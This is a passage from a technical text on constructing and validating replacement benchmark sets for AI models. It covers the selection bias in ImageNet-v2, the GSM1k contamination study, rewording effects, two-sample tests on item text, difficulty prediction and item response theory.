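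The measurements used for matching can't reveal the problem. Engstrom and colleagues compare it to matching fair coins to rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads all ten times. Their records are identical to those of the rigged coins, so you can only tell them apart by flipping them again.

So Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgments from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. The new set had appeared to be 2 points ahead, but now it was about 5 points behind. Both figures were higher than in the first study, probably because the workers were screened and paid differently, but they couldn't tell which images were old.

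The original data also showed the bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as it should if noise is the cause.

To correct for the bias, they estimated how accurate models would be if the new images had the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. They did this in three ways:

| Estimate | Remaining drop |
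|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting by the new measurements | 5.7 points |
| Adding a jackknife correction | 4.6 points |
| Modelling the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

Reweighting alone still corrects too little, because even 40 judgments contain some noise. The jackknife recalculates the result leaving out one worker at a time and uses the change to estimate the remaining bias. The last method fits smooth curves to the true frequencies and treats the workers' judgments as random draws around those frequencies. This method brought the slope of new scores against old ones down from 1.13 to 1.01, so there was no longer clear evidence that better models' scores fell less.

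The remaining 3.6 points aren't necessarily overfitting. Some workers select more images than others regardless of what they see, which adds noise that the correction ignores. Workers' standards may also have changed over the years, in which case the old images had passed both the original and the later standards, while the new images had passed only the later ones.

Evaluators of language models run into the same bias when they select new items by measured pass rate. Suppose the candidates are 15 points easier on average than the old items, and pass rates average about 60% with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the evaluator picks candidates whose measured pass rates match the old ones, the new set will still be too easy by roughly this much:

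| Answers per item | Reliability | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.64 | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 0.86 | 2.1 points |
| 40 | 0.96 | 0.6 points |

The answers have to come from different test takers, because forty runs of one model measure only how hard the items are for that model. ARC-AGI-2 has few human attempts per puzzle, so it could also have this bias if its new and old puzzles differed in true difficulty.

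The remedy is to test the finished sets on answers that were not used to choose the items. The averages from those answers are unbiased, and the evaluator can use them in an equivalence test.

### GSM1k, a second set of school arithmetic problems

The closest counterpart to ImageNet-v2 for language models is GSM1k. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built it to mirror GSM8k, a set of arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By mid-2024 the top models scored above 95% on GSM8k, and many researchers suspected that its problems had leaked into training data.

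Human annotators wrote all the new problems without help from a language model. Each annotator saw three GSM8k problems of a given estimated difficulty and wrote new ones to match. Zhang and colleagues estimated difficulty by the number of calculation steps in the solution, and they requested the same mix of step counts as in GSM8k. They then discarded many of the results:

| Stage | Problems left |
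|---|---|
| First drafts | 2,108 |
| After review and a second, independent solution | 1,419 |
| After a quality audit | 1,375 |
| After matching the size of the answers | 1,205 |

The last cut was necessary because the new problems tended to have slightly larger answers, and language models struggle with large numbers.

Anyone can read off the size of an answer exactly, so it has none of the noise that spoiled the ImageNet match. But the matched properties capture only part of what makes a problem hard. Two problems can each take four steps and have the answer 36, even though only one has confusing wording. Zhang and colleagues call the step count a rough estimate and note that it doesn't necessarily track true difficulty.

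The quality checks probably also made the new set easier. Reviewers threw out any problem on which the second annotator reached a different answer. That check removes faulty problems, but it also removes sound problems that people often get wrong.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including Gemini, GPT and Claude, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did better on the new set. Even models with large drops could solve unfamiliar problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

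Small gaps for single models mean little, because with about 1,200 problems in each set, a model that solves 80% of them will often show a gap of up to 3 points by chance. A consistent drop across a whole family of models is more convincing.

Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8k's test problems tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of partial memorisation, but say memorisation can't be the whole explanation because one of the models with the largest gaps gave those problems a fairly low probability.

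### How much the checks on GSM1k could detect

The conclusion that models had overfitted to GSM8k depends on GSM1k being no harder than GSM8k. Zhang and colleagues checked this in three ways, some considerably stronger than others.

Nineteen annotators saw groups of five problems, four from GSM8k and one from GSM1k, and were paid for spotting the odd one out. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. If the attempts are independent, the difference is 1.6 standard errors (two-sided p = 0.11), and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 19.5% to 24.2%.

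Even at the top of that range, annotators would recognise only about one new problem in twenty and guess the rest. The interval should be somewhat wider, because each annotator made about 63 attempts and some people are better at this than others. The result is good evidence that the problems look alike to people, but weak evidence about difficulty, since a problem can be harder without looking unusual. A trained classifier might also find differences that people miss.

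In the next check, 14 annotators solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They solved an average of 4.07 from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k, with standard deviations of 0.93 and 1.11. Zhang and colleagues infer that the new set is comparable and perhaps slightly easier. But if the two results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.5 fewer problems solved on GSM1k to 1.1 more. Half a problem is an eighth of the GSM8k average, so the new set could be noticeably harder for people or much easier. If the same people took both tests, a paired analysis might give a narrower interval, but practice could have helped them on the set they took second.

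The last check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two language models trained only on data from before 2021, so their training data can't have included GSM8k. Each scored about the same on both sets. This would be the most relevant check if the models were stronger, but they can solve very few problems of this kind.

If the new problems were harder by half a unit on the one-parameter scale, a model that solves 3% of the old problems would score only 1.2 points lower on the new ones, with a standard error of 0.7. A model that solves 80% of the old problems would score 9 points lower.

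The main results give a better argument for a fair match. Zhang and colleagues compared models with similar GSM8k scores, and some had large drops on the second set while others had almost none. A harder set should lower such models' scores by similar amounts. The uneven drops support the claim that certain model families overfitted, but they don't show that the two sets are equally hard to within a point or two.

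Zhang and colleagues ask readers to treat the sets as "only highly similar, but not identically distributed". They kept GSM1k private at first but promised to release it by June 2025, so a newer model's score on it may be inflated by training on its questions, the same problem GSM1k was built to expose.

### Rewriting the old items

Rewriting preserves the content of each item exactly. It also pairs every new item with an old one, and this pairing can reduce the number of items needed. The simplest version is a template that replaces names and numbers. Zhang and colleagues object that templates cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. New numbers can also change the difficulty if they make the arithmetic longer.

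Changing only the wording of a problem can still change scores a lot. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and a set of harder mathematics problems. A second model discarded versions whose correct answer had changed, which left about 20 rewordings per problem. Eight open-weight models then answered the originals and the rewordings, and another model graded their answers.

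Their headline range of 74.7 points is the gap between counting a problem as solved if the model got any version right and counting it only if the model got every version right. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems, 99.2% when any correct version was enough, and 38.2% when every version had to be correct. A wide range doesn't require any single rewording to lower accuracy much, since a model with an independent 95% chance on each of 20 versions would get all of them right only 36% of the time.

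Across all the models and benchmarks in the study, 67.2% of problems changed between right and wrong under at least one rewording. A single rewording changed the result for 30% of those, or about a fifth of all problems. The single-rewording figures are more useful for a replacement set, which has one new wording per item.

Rewording a problem can turn right answers wrong and wrong answers right, and these changes partly cancel out in the total score. The net effect depends on the type of rewording. Turning a problem into something like a computer program made 41.2% of right answers wrong and 21.6% of wrong answers right. The models' average accuracy on the originals was 59.4%, so if the problems reworded this way were typical, the score would fall by about 16 points. Putting words into symbols made 25.3% of right answers wrong and 20.1% of wrong answers right, which would lower the score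 by about 7 points under the same assumption.

Extra whitespace turned 11.7% of right answers into wrong ones, while splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions did this to 48.9%. Rewordings that kept the length roughly the same caused the fewest of these errors on average. The types of change that caused the most errors were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. A rewritten set could therefore be harder for nearly all of them, and the lower scores would look just like the result of a leak in the old set.

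Some of the errors may come from faulty rewordings. Thakur and colleagues did not have people check the rewordings or the grading. With other models in those roles, the share of problems whose answers went from right to wrong under at least one rewording fell from 45.9% to between 34% and 36%.

The paper's opening example is doubtful. It asks for the total thickness of four books, and Phi-4 is marked wrong on one rewording for answering that there is not enough information. The part of that rewording printed in the paper is a series of questions without the measurements. If the full version leaves them out too, Phi-4 was right and the checking model should have discarded the item.

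An evaluator who rewrites items should have people confirm that each version is still solvable, and keep its length and structure close to the original. Writing two new versions of every item and randomly assigning one to each set produces two sets that match by design. Both may still be harder than the original set, so linking their scores to old ones requires a separate comparison, using models that can't have memorised the old items.

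## Comparing the two sets as text

Comparing the wording of two finished sets is the easiest way to check them, because no one has to answer the questions. Zhang and colleagues asked people to pick out the GSM1k problem from a group of problems. A trained classifier can use many more clues than a person can, and its success rate can be used to test whether the sets' wording differs significantly.

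### The classifier two-sample test

A two-sample test checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. Classical versions such as the t-test compare one number per observation, which doesn't work well for text. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, study a version that works on anything a classifier can sort:

1. Label every old item 0 and every new item 1, and pool them.
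2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to guess an item's label from its text.
4. Calculate the share of held-out items that the classifier labels correctly.
5. Compare that share with 1/2.

If both sets are the same size and come from the same distribution, an item's text doesn't help a classifier predict which set it came from. The classifier's accuracy on n held-out items then varies around 1/2 with a standard error of √(1/(4n)). Only high accuracy is evidence of a difference, so the test is one-sided. At the 5% level, it rejects the hypothesis of a single distribution when accuracy exceeds 1/2 by more than 1.645 standard errors.

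| Held-out items | Observed accuracy | z | p | Accuracy needed to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 54% | 0.7 | 0.23 | 59.1% |
| 500 | 54% | 1.8 | 0.04 | 53.7% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 2.0 | 0.02 | 50.8% |

Holding out a quarter of the problems from two sets the size of HumanEval (164 problems each) leaves 82 for the test. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives the test a 23% chance of detecting a difference with 82 held-out items, 72% with 500, and nearly 100% with 10,000. The test is therefore likely to miss a small difference between small sets, but with large sets it will detect differences too small to matter.

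Classifier accuracy gives a limit on score differences only if the classifier is the best possible one. If that classifier is right with probability a, the share of items with any given property differs between the two sources by at most 2a − 1. This applies to the share of items a model answers correctly, so its expected score also differs by at most that amount. A best possible accuracy of 51% would limit the difference to 2 percentage points, and 54% would limit it to 8.

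The accuracy of the best possible classifier, a, is unknown. The accuracy of the evaluator's own classifier is only a lower bound on a. Even if that classifier does no better than chance, a better one might separate the sets easily, so a chance-level result puts no upper limit on the difference in scores.

### Permutation tests and other refinements

Holding out part of the pool leaves the classifier fewer items to learn from. In *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019) avoid this split by using a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the data. Each item is missing from about a third of the resamples, so the trees trained without it can together predict its label.

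The errors from this procedure depend on one another, so the simple standard error no longer applies. Hediger and colleagues use a permutation test instead. They record the error with the real labels, then repeatedly shuffle the labels at random, train a new forest, and record its error. After K shuffles, the p-value is one plus the number of shuffles that gave a lower error, divided by K + 1. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

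One demonstration used two samples of 300 observations with five features each. Every feature had the same distribution in both samples, but the last two features were positively correlated in the second sample. The test rejected the hypothesis that the samples came from the same distribution (p = 0.0099), and the forest's feature importance measure identified those two features. Similarly, two test sets might have equally many long problems and equally many problems with large numbers, but the long problems might be the ones with large numbers in only one set.

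A classifier's accuracy needs adjusting when the two sets differ in size. With 900 old items and 100 new ones, a classifier that always guesses "old" is right 90% of the time without having learned anything. Hediger and colleagues calculate the error rate separately for each set and average the two, which gives this classifier an error rate of 50%, the same as random guessing.

Questions that share a reading passage all have to go on the same side of the split. Otherwise the classifier can identify a question's set by recognising a passage from its training part, even if the passages were assigned to the two sets at random. With a set of reworded items, separating related items can instead lower accuracy and hide a real difference, because a classifier that trained on an old item may give its held-out rewording the old item's label. The remedy is to keep each pair on the same side of the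 split and to shuffle by swapping labels within pairs.

Accuracy also ignores the classifier's confidence, so a guess made with 51% confidence counts as much as one made with 99%. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) instead averages the logarithm of the odds that the classifier assigns to the correct label. A confidence of 51% contributes 0.04 and one of 99% contributes 4.6. The paper also uses a permutation test. In its simulations with 100 observations per sample and 100 features, this score detected differences more often than accuracy did with the same kind of classifier. Another common score is the AUC, the chance that the classifier rates a random new item as more likely to be new than a random old item. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the sets apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

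The evaluator must also decide how to represent each item for the classifier. The simplest option is to count words. Another is to use an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that a language model produces for a text, with similar texts getting similar numbers. Lopez-Paz and Oquab explain that a simple classifier misses complicated patterns, while a flexible one finds more of them but needs more training items, which leaves fewer for the test.

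A difference in topic is easy to detect even with small samples. Lopez-Paz and Oquab applied their test to papers from a machine-learning conference, sorted into categories. With 138 to 394 held-out papers, the test used a small neural network and distinguished every pair of different categories in all trials. When both samples came from the same category, it found a difference 0.2% of the time.

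### The kernel alternative

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, compare two samples without training a classifier. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two items are. For old items x and new items y,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The first two averages measure how similar items are within each set, leaving out comparisons of an item with itself. The third measures similarity across the sets. If the averages are 0.62 within the old set, 0.60 within the new one and 0.58 across them, MMD² is 0.06. If both sets come from one distribution, items are on average as similar across the sets as within them, and MMD² is close to zero. A permutation test can show whether the measured value is too large to be due to chance.

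The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off smoothly with the distance between two embeddings. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes the standard practice of using the median distance between all pairs of observations to set how fast similarity falls. Gretton and colleagues show that, with this kernel, the MMD of two distributions is zero only if they are identical. Some other kernels lack this property. With a quadratic kernel, for example, the MMD is zero for any two distributions with the same mean and variance.

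The guarantee covers the embeddings, not the items themselves. If an easy item and a hard one have nearly the same embedding, no kernel can recover the difference.

The better method depends on how the two sets differ. Hediger and colleagues found that random forests do very well when the samples differ in single features, even a few among many, and that kernel tests may be better when the difference lies mostly in the relationships between features. Gretton and colleagues provide a way to see which differences the MMD has detected. For any item, the evaluator can subtract its average similarity to the new set from its average similarity to the old one. The items with the most extreme results are the most typical of one set.

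Neither method, as ordinarily used, can show that two sets match. Liu and Gandy (2026) therefore built equivalence tests for the MMD in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, with a margin chosen in advance. They found that a version based on a normal approximation could declare equivalence too often when the margin was small. A version based on resampling avoided this but had less power.

This solves the statistical problem, but the evaluator still has to set the margin in units of MMD, and nobody knows how many points of score an MMD of 0.05 corresponds to. Liu and Gandy suggest setting the margin at the smallest difference the test can detect with a given power. This has the same weakness as Lakens's fallback for averages, because what counts as negligible then depends on the sample size.

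### Rejecting over differences that don't matter

A new test set is usually written later than the old one, and text changes over time in ways unrelated to difficulty. The clearest evidence comes from research on membership inference, the task of detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. To test their methods, researchers needed texts from the training data and comparable texts from outside it. Many took the outside texts from the same source but from after the model's training had ended.

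*SoK* (2024) checked whether such collections were really comparable. It trained random forests on word counts alone, without consulting the language model at all:

| Collection | AUC | Words that gave the set away |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles on events | 0.99 | Years, such as 2014 and 2023 |
| Excerpts from copyrighted books | 0.94 | Pieces of contractions, such as "didn" |
| Whole books from Project Gutenberg | 0.997 | Template text, such as "ebook" |
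| The same books without the first and last tenth | 0.89 | Old spellings and outdated racial terms |
| Abstracts of research papers | 0.60 | Newer topics, such as "github" |

The two groups in the Gutenberg collection were matched by original publication year, but the classifier could still tell them apart because the website had changed the standard text it adds to each book. Cutting off the beginnings and ends of the books removed most of that text, but other differences still allowed the classifier to separate the groups.

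*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) separated such collections with similar classifiers and with simple rules that look for dates. Despite these warnings, *FiMMIA* (2025) ran simple classifiers on recently proposed collections of texts and images and still found severe differences in most of them.

Two arithmetic items show how little this can have to do with difficulty:

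- Old: In 2019, Maria bought 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gave away 9. How many did she have left?
- New: In 2026, Priya bought 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gave away 9. How many did she have left?

An old item and a new item may both require computing 4 × 12 − 9 = 39. If all the old items mention 2019 and all the new ones mention 2026, a classifier trained to predict which set an item came from will be right every time, even though the sets are probably equally hard for any current model.

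The clues a classifier uses to tell the two sets apart are more useful than the p-value. Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend looking at the features the classifier relies on and the items it labels with the most confidence. An evaluator can then decide which differences could affect difficulty. The evaluator can usually ignore a different year but not larger answers, which is why problems were discarded from GSM1k until the answers matched in size.

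### Passing when the features miss the difficulty

The opposite error is more dangerous because it gives false reassurance. Consider these two equations:

- Old: Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0.
- New: Solve x² − 5x + 5 = 0.

The two equations differ in one digit. The first factors into (x − 2)(x − 3), so a solver can guess the answers 2 and 3. The second has no whole-number solutions and needs the quadratic formula. If the numbers vary from item to item, no single digit marks the harder equations. The classifier would have to determine from the coefficients whether each equation factors, which it is unlikely to learn from a few hundred examples.

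An extra inference can be just as hard to detect:

- Old: Every wug is a dax. Every dax is a fep. Tom is a wug. Is Tom a dax?
- New: Every wug is a dax. Every dax is a fep. Tom is a wug. Is Tom a fep?

The new question takes two steps, one more than the old question. If every item uses different invented words, the classifier can't learn anything from ordinary word counts.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) contains real edits of this kind. Its annotators made simple and hard versions of mathematics problems. The simple edits mostly change numbers without changing the method of solution. The hard ones may make a key number so large that trying every case is infeasible, or change a condition so that a convenient symmetry disappears. A classifier would probably detect much larger numbers throughout one set, but a missing symmetry produces no similar pattern in the text.

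Small edits barely change a text's embedding. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), a study of how altered examples affect language models, edited logic problems had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.97 with the originals, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. A test on embeddings can still detect a small shift if all the items move in the same direction, but the sets will look alike if each edit moves its item a short way in a different direction.

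### Comparing like with like

One fix is to remove harmless clues before running the test, for example by replacing every name and date with a placeholder. This is easy and worth doing, but other clues may remain, as the Gutenberg books show.

When a difference can't be deleted, the evaluator can use a conditional two-sample test. It checks whether some features Y have the same distribution in both sets among items with the same value of other features X. If X is the topic and Y is everything else about the wording, the test detects algebra items that have become longer but not a difference in the mix of topics, which needs its own check.

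With a handful of topics, the evaluator simply averages the classifier's accuracy over the topics and shuffles labels only within each topic. The comparison is much harder when X is continuous, as an embedding is. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) prove in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that, without further assumptions, any test that keeps false alarms at 5% will detect any given real difference at most 5% of the time. Almost no two items share the same value of X, so the test cannot compare them directly and has to assume that similar values of X lead to similar distributions of Y.

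Lee and colleagues offer two ways to proceed under such assumptions. The first treats the set label as a third variable and tests whether it is independent of Y once X is known. Many methods exist for this, but they assume that the number of items with each label is random, whereas the evaluator fixes the sizes of the sets. Lee and colleagues therefore draw the sizes at random and discard some items. With 500 items in each set and their adjustment parameter at 0.05, the test uses 874 of the 1,000 items.

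The second way is to reweight one set until its distribution of X matches the other's. If 30% of the old items and 60% of the new ones are geometry, each new geometry item gets a weight of 0.5 and every other new item gets 1.75. A weighted version of the classifier test or the MMD then compares the sets.

Both approaches require every value of X to be possible in both sets. If all the old items mention 2019 and all the new ones mention 2026, there are no items from the same year to compare, and weighting can't fix that. Conditioning also relies on the evaluator's judgment that differences in X don't affect difficulty. If the new topics are harder, the new set will pass a test that conditions on topic even though it is harder than the old one.

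### Using models' results in place of the text

A more direct fix is to run the same two-sample test on how models respond to the items. Each item is represented by a row of ones and zeros recording which reference models answered it correctly, and the classifier tries to predict which set the item came from. Years and names then matter only if they change the models' answers, and an extra inference required by an item shows up in its row if it makes some of the models fail.

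This is a suggestion, not an established method. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* built such a table for its pool of models, but used it to compare how difficult the items were for models and for students, not to compare two test sets.

The test could detect differences that don't show up in averages. In the earlier example, every item in set A has difficulty 0, while half the items in set B have difficulty −2 and half have +2. Five models of ability 0 would all score 50% on both sets. All five would be right or all five wrong on about 6% of items in A, but on 53% of items in B, because B's items are either easy or hard for all of them. A classifier that guessed B whenever the five agreed, and A otherwise, would be right 73% of the time.

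With enough items, such a test would still reject because of trivial differences between the sets, and its result would apply only to the models on the panel. The panel would also need models that had not seen the old set, because a leak changes the rows of answers too. An evaluator can also use the same answers to estimate each item's difficulty, which shows how large a mismatch is and which set is harder.

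### Predicting difficulty without collecting answers

Sometimes evaluators cannot let anyone answer the items in advance. Exam boards, for example, risk leaking new questions if they show them to candidates, so they have long tried to predict difficulty from the text.

In 2024, the US National Board of Medical Examiners ran a competition on 667 retired questions from the medical licensing exam. Over 300 candidates had answered each one, so its difficulty for people was well known. Teams received 466 questions with their difficulties and had to predict the other 201. The best of 17 teams had a typical error of 0.299, compared with 0.311 for a baseline that predicted the average difficulty every time (Yaneva, North and colleagues, 2024, *Findings from the First Shared Task on Automated Prediction of Difficulty*). The best team's squared error was less than 8% below the baseline's.

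More data doesn't seem to solve the problem. An earlier study used 12,038 questions from the same exam and reduced the typical error only from 0.237 to 0.225. Its predictions correlated at 0.32 with the real difficulties. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) cites the study as evidence that the item alone provides little information about its difficulty. One likely reason is that the exam's writers follow strict rules against padding, misleading details and clumsy wording, which remove many of the surface features that could have helped predict difficulty.

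Prediction works much better on some other exams. *Prediction of Item Difficulty* (2025) used reading questions from New York and Texas state tests for grades 3 to 8 and reached a correlation of 0.77. The features described the test and its context as well as the language, so part of this success may come from telling tests for different grades apart. Two sets made for the same purpose would have less variation of that kind to aid prediction.

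Language models can judge difficulty directly, and they do it better by comparing two items than by rating one at a time. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, showed six open-weight models pairs of medical exam questions and asked which would be harder for candidates. Each question appeared in at least 40 comparisons, and the models saw each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. Xiong and colleagues turned the judgments into a difficulty scale with the Bradley–Terry model, which applies the one-parameter curve to the gap in difficulty between two items.

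The best judge, Gemma 4 31B, ranked about 64% of pairs correctly by difficulty, and more than 80% when the real difficulties were far apart. For most judges, 10 to 15 comparisons per item gave about 95% of the correlation reached with 40. Extra comparisons didn't make up for a weak judge.

On the training part of the competition's questions, Gemma's comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.42 with real difficulty, and its direct ratings had one of 0.35. Adding simple features and signals from models that answered the questions brought the correlation to 0.45 on the held-out part. On the physician assistant exam, the best combination reached 0.49. Claude Opus 5, a stronger commercial model, did about as well on both exams by rating each question once.

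This is clear progress over the competition's winner, which had a rank correlation of 0.25. It also updates the results of an earlier paper. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* reported that models' average rank correlation was 0.13 on the same medical questions and 0.28 across four exams.

The models' predictions in that study also clustered in a narrow range towards the easy end, so a model may rate both sets as easy even if one is much harder. The predictions were closer to one another than to the students' results. Averaging several models' predictions reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share.

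A different approach predicts difficulty from a model's internal activity. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to translate about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions into 20 languages. They fed the problems to four small language models and recorded the numbers inside each layer after the last word. They then trained a probe, here a simple linear formula, to predict difficulty from those numbers, using about 3,000 problems, and tested it on about 1,000 others.

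Within one language, the rank correlation between predicted and real difficulty averaged 0.80 to 0.85, depending on the model. For probes trained in one language and tested in another, the correlation still averaged 0.76 to 0.78. These figures are slightly inflated because Civelli and colleagues used the test problems to pick the best layer and settings.

So far the multilingual result covers only mathematics. Training the probes also takes thousands of problems with known difficulties, and those difficulties come from human contestants. An evaluator who wants the sets to be equally hard for models could instead train a probe on how often reference models solved the old items, but would have to show separately that the probe works on the new items.

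### What prediction error does to a comparison

Random errors on single items average out over a whole set, but predictions also have a systematic error that does not, because they stay too close to the average. If predictions have a correlation of r with true difficulty and the predictor minimises squared error, a prediction moves on average only r² of the way from the mean to an item's true difficulty. The predicted gap between two sets shrinks by the same factor if the gap has the same mixture of visible and invisible causes as ordinary differences between items.

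Dividing the predicted gap by r² corrects for this but also magnifies the random error. The table shows the effect for two sets of 500 items whose pass rates have a standard deviation of 0.30. Its figures are calculated as if all the published correlations came from such items.

| Source of the correlation | r | A real 10-point gap appears as | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,038 medical questions, text features | 0.32 | 1.0 points | 5.6 points |
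| Xiong and colleagues, medical questions | 0.44 | 1.9 points | 3.9 points |
| *Prediction of Item Difficulty*, reading | 0.77 | 5.9 points | 1.6 points |
| Civelli and colleagues, mathematics | 0.82 | 6.7 points | 1.3 points |

With the best methods for medical questions, an evaluator could see a predicted gap of 2 points and consider it negligible when the new set is really 10 points harder. After correction, the 95% interval would extend more than 7 points in each direction, which is far too wide for a useful margin.

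The correction also fails if the new set is harder for a reason that the predictor's features don't capture. If every new item needs an extra inference that doesn't affect the features, the predicted gap is zero, and it remains zero after dividing by r². A change in writing style can cause the opposite error, a predicted gap when the two sets are equally difficult.

Predictions are even less suitable for selecting items. In the earlier example, where the candidates were 15 points easier than the old items, matching on the pass rate from three answers per item left a gap of 5.4 points. Matching on predictions with r = 0.44 would leave 1 − r² of the 15-point gap, or about 12 points.

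Even one answer per item can be more informative than these predictions. With the same spread of pass rates and an average of 60%, a single right-or-wrong result from a randomly chosen reference model has a reliability of about 0.38. The comparable figure for a predictor is r², which is about 0.2 for Xiong and colleagues' medical questions. Predictors as good as those for reading and mathematics would be more informative than a single answer, but less informative than ten answers per item, which have a reliability of 0.86.

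Predicted difficulty is useful as a supplement. Xiong and colleagues cite work from 1993 showing that an exam board can use information about items to supplement, or even replace, candidates' answers when it places a new form on an existing scale. But evaluators of AI models can usually collect at least some answers. Xiong and colleagues ran all their open-weight models on a university platform without sending any questions to an outside company, and an evaluator with a secret test set can collect answers from reference models in the same way.

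## Estimating item difficulties and comparing their distributions

Once reference models have answered both sets, an evaluator can estimate each item's difficulty and compare the two distributions. This comparison shows which set is harder, by how much, and at which levels of model ability. But common ways of estimating and plotting difficulties can hide a real difference or make equally hard sets look different.

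### Discrimination and guessing

The one-parameter curve assumes that every item separates strong models from weak ones equally well, and that a very weak model almost never answers correctly. The two-parameter curve gives each item its own *discrimination*, a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The three-parameter curve adds a guessing level, c, the chance of success for a model with no relevant ability:

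P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

With a = 1 and c = 0, this is the one-parameter curve again. The chance of a correct answer changes like this:

| Ability minus difficulty | a = 1, c = 0 | a = 2, c = 0 | a = 0.5, c = 0 | a = 1, c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 12% | 38% | 45% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 62% | 80% |

Two sets can therefore have identical difficulties and still give different scores. If every item in both sets has difficulty 0, but a is 2 in one set and 0.5 in the other, a model of ability 1 scores 88% on the first and 62% on the second. An evaluator who uses the richer curves has to compare the expected scores they imply, not just the difficulties.

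The two-parameter curve also changes what ability means. Answers to highly discriminating items count for more, so two models with the same score can get different ability estimates, as *Position* (2025) points out.

### Fitting the curves to a table of answers

The fitting program takes the table of right and wrong answers and looks for the abilities and item properties that make it most probable.

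If the abilities are already known, an item's estimated difficulty under the one-parameter curve is the value at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. For four models with abilities of −1, 0, 1 and 2, an item that two of them solve has an estimated difficulty of 0.5, and an item that three solve has one of about −0.9. If all four solve an item, there is no finite estimate, because lowering the difficulty always improves the fit.

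The abilities are usually unknown too. One method estimates difficulties from the current ability estimates, then abilities from the new difficulties, and repeats until neither changes. With this method, adding models never fully removes the error in the difficulties, because each model brings another unknown ability. According to the review *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021), the error fades if the number of items grows as well. AI test sets usually have plenty of items, so the error is less of a problem for them than for a short exam. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) avoided this method when estimating the difficulty of 14,042 MMLU items from the answers of 1,000 open-weight models.

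The usual alternative treats the abilities as draws from a population, typically one that follows a bell curve, and averages over the possible abilities. Bayesian methods also assume a distribution for the difficulties, called a *prior*. They combine it with the answers to get a *posterior*, which describes how plausible each value is given the prior and the answers. Programs calculate the posterior either by drawing thousands of samples from it (Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC) or by a faster approximation called variational inference.

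### One ability and independent answers

All three curves assume that a single ability determines a model's chance of answering each item correctly. Paquin and Jain tested this on MMLU by giving each model one ability for science and mathematics items and another for the rest. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, which is very high but reliably below 1.

Even with a correlation that high, the difference between the two abilities can matter when the mix of subjects changes. If both abilities have a standard deviation of 1, a typical model's two abilities differ by about 0.26. Replacing a set with no science items with an all-science set could then move that model's score by 6 or 7 points, even if the items were equally hard on average. Changing the subject of a tenth of the items would move it by less than 1 point. For two sets with nearly the same content, estimating one ability per model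 is probably good enough.

The curves also assume that, once ability is known, success on one item does not help predict success on another. Items that share a reading passage break this assumption, which makes the estimated difficulties look more precise than they are. Twenty versions of a problem produced from one template have the same effect, since a model that has learned the trick will probably solve them all.

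Paquin and Jain warn that MMLU items on one subject share their topic, source and format, and they put the effective number of items closer to 57, the number of subjects, than to 14,042, the number of items. That estimate is probably too low for comparing average difficulty. In their data, an item's subject explains only about 14% of the variation in difficulty. If the subjects were equal in size, the formula for grouped items given earlier would put the effective number at about 410. It is higher still when two sets have the same number of items from each subject, because differences between subjects cancel out.

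### How separate fits erase the difference

The curves contain only the difference between ability and difficulty, so every fit has to choose its own zero. Suppose an evaluator fits each set separately and the program puts zero at the set's average difficulty. If the new set is harder throughout, the difference disappears:

| | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| True difficulties | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
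| After centring each set on zero | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| After rescaling each set to run from 0 to 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Expected score of a model of ability 1 | 70% | 50% |

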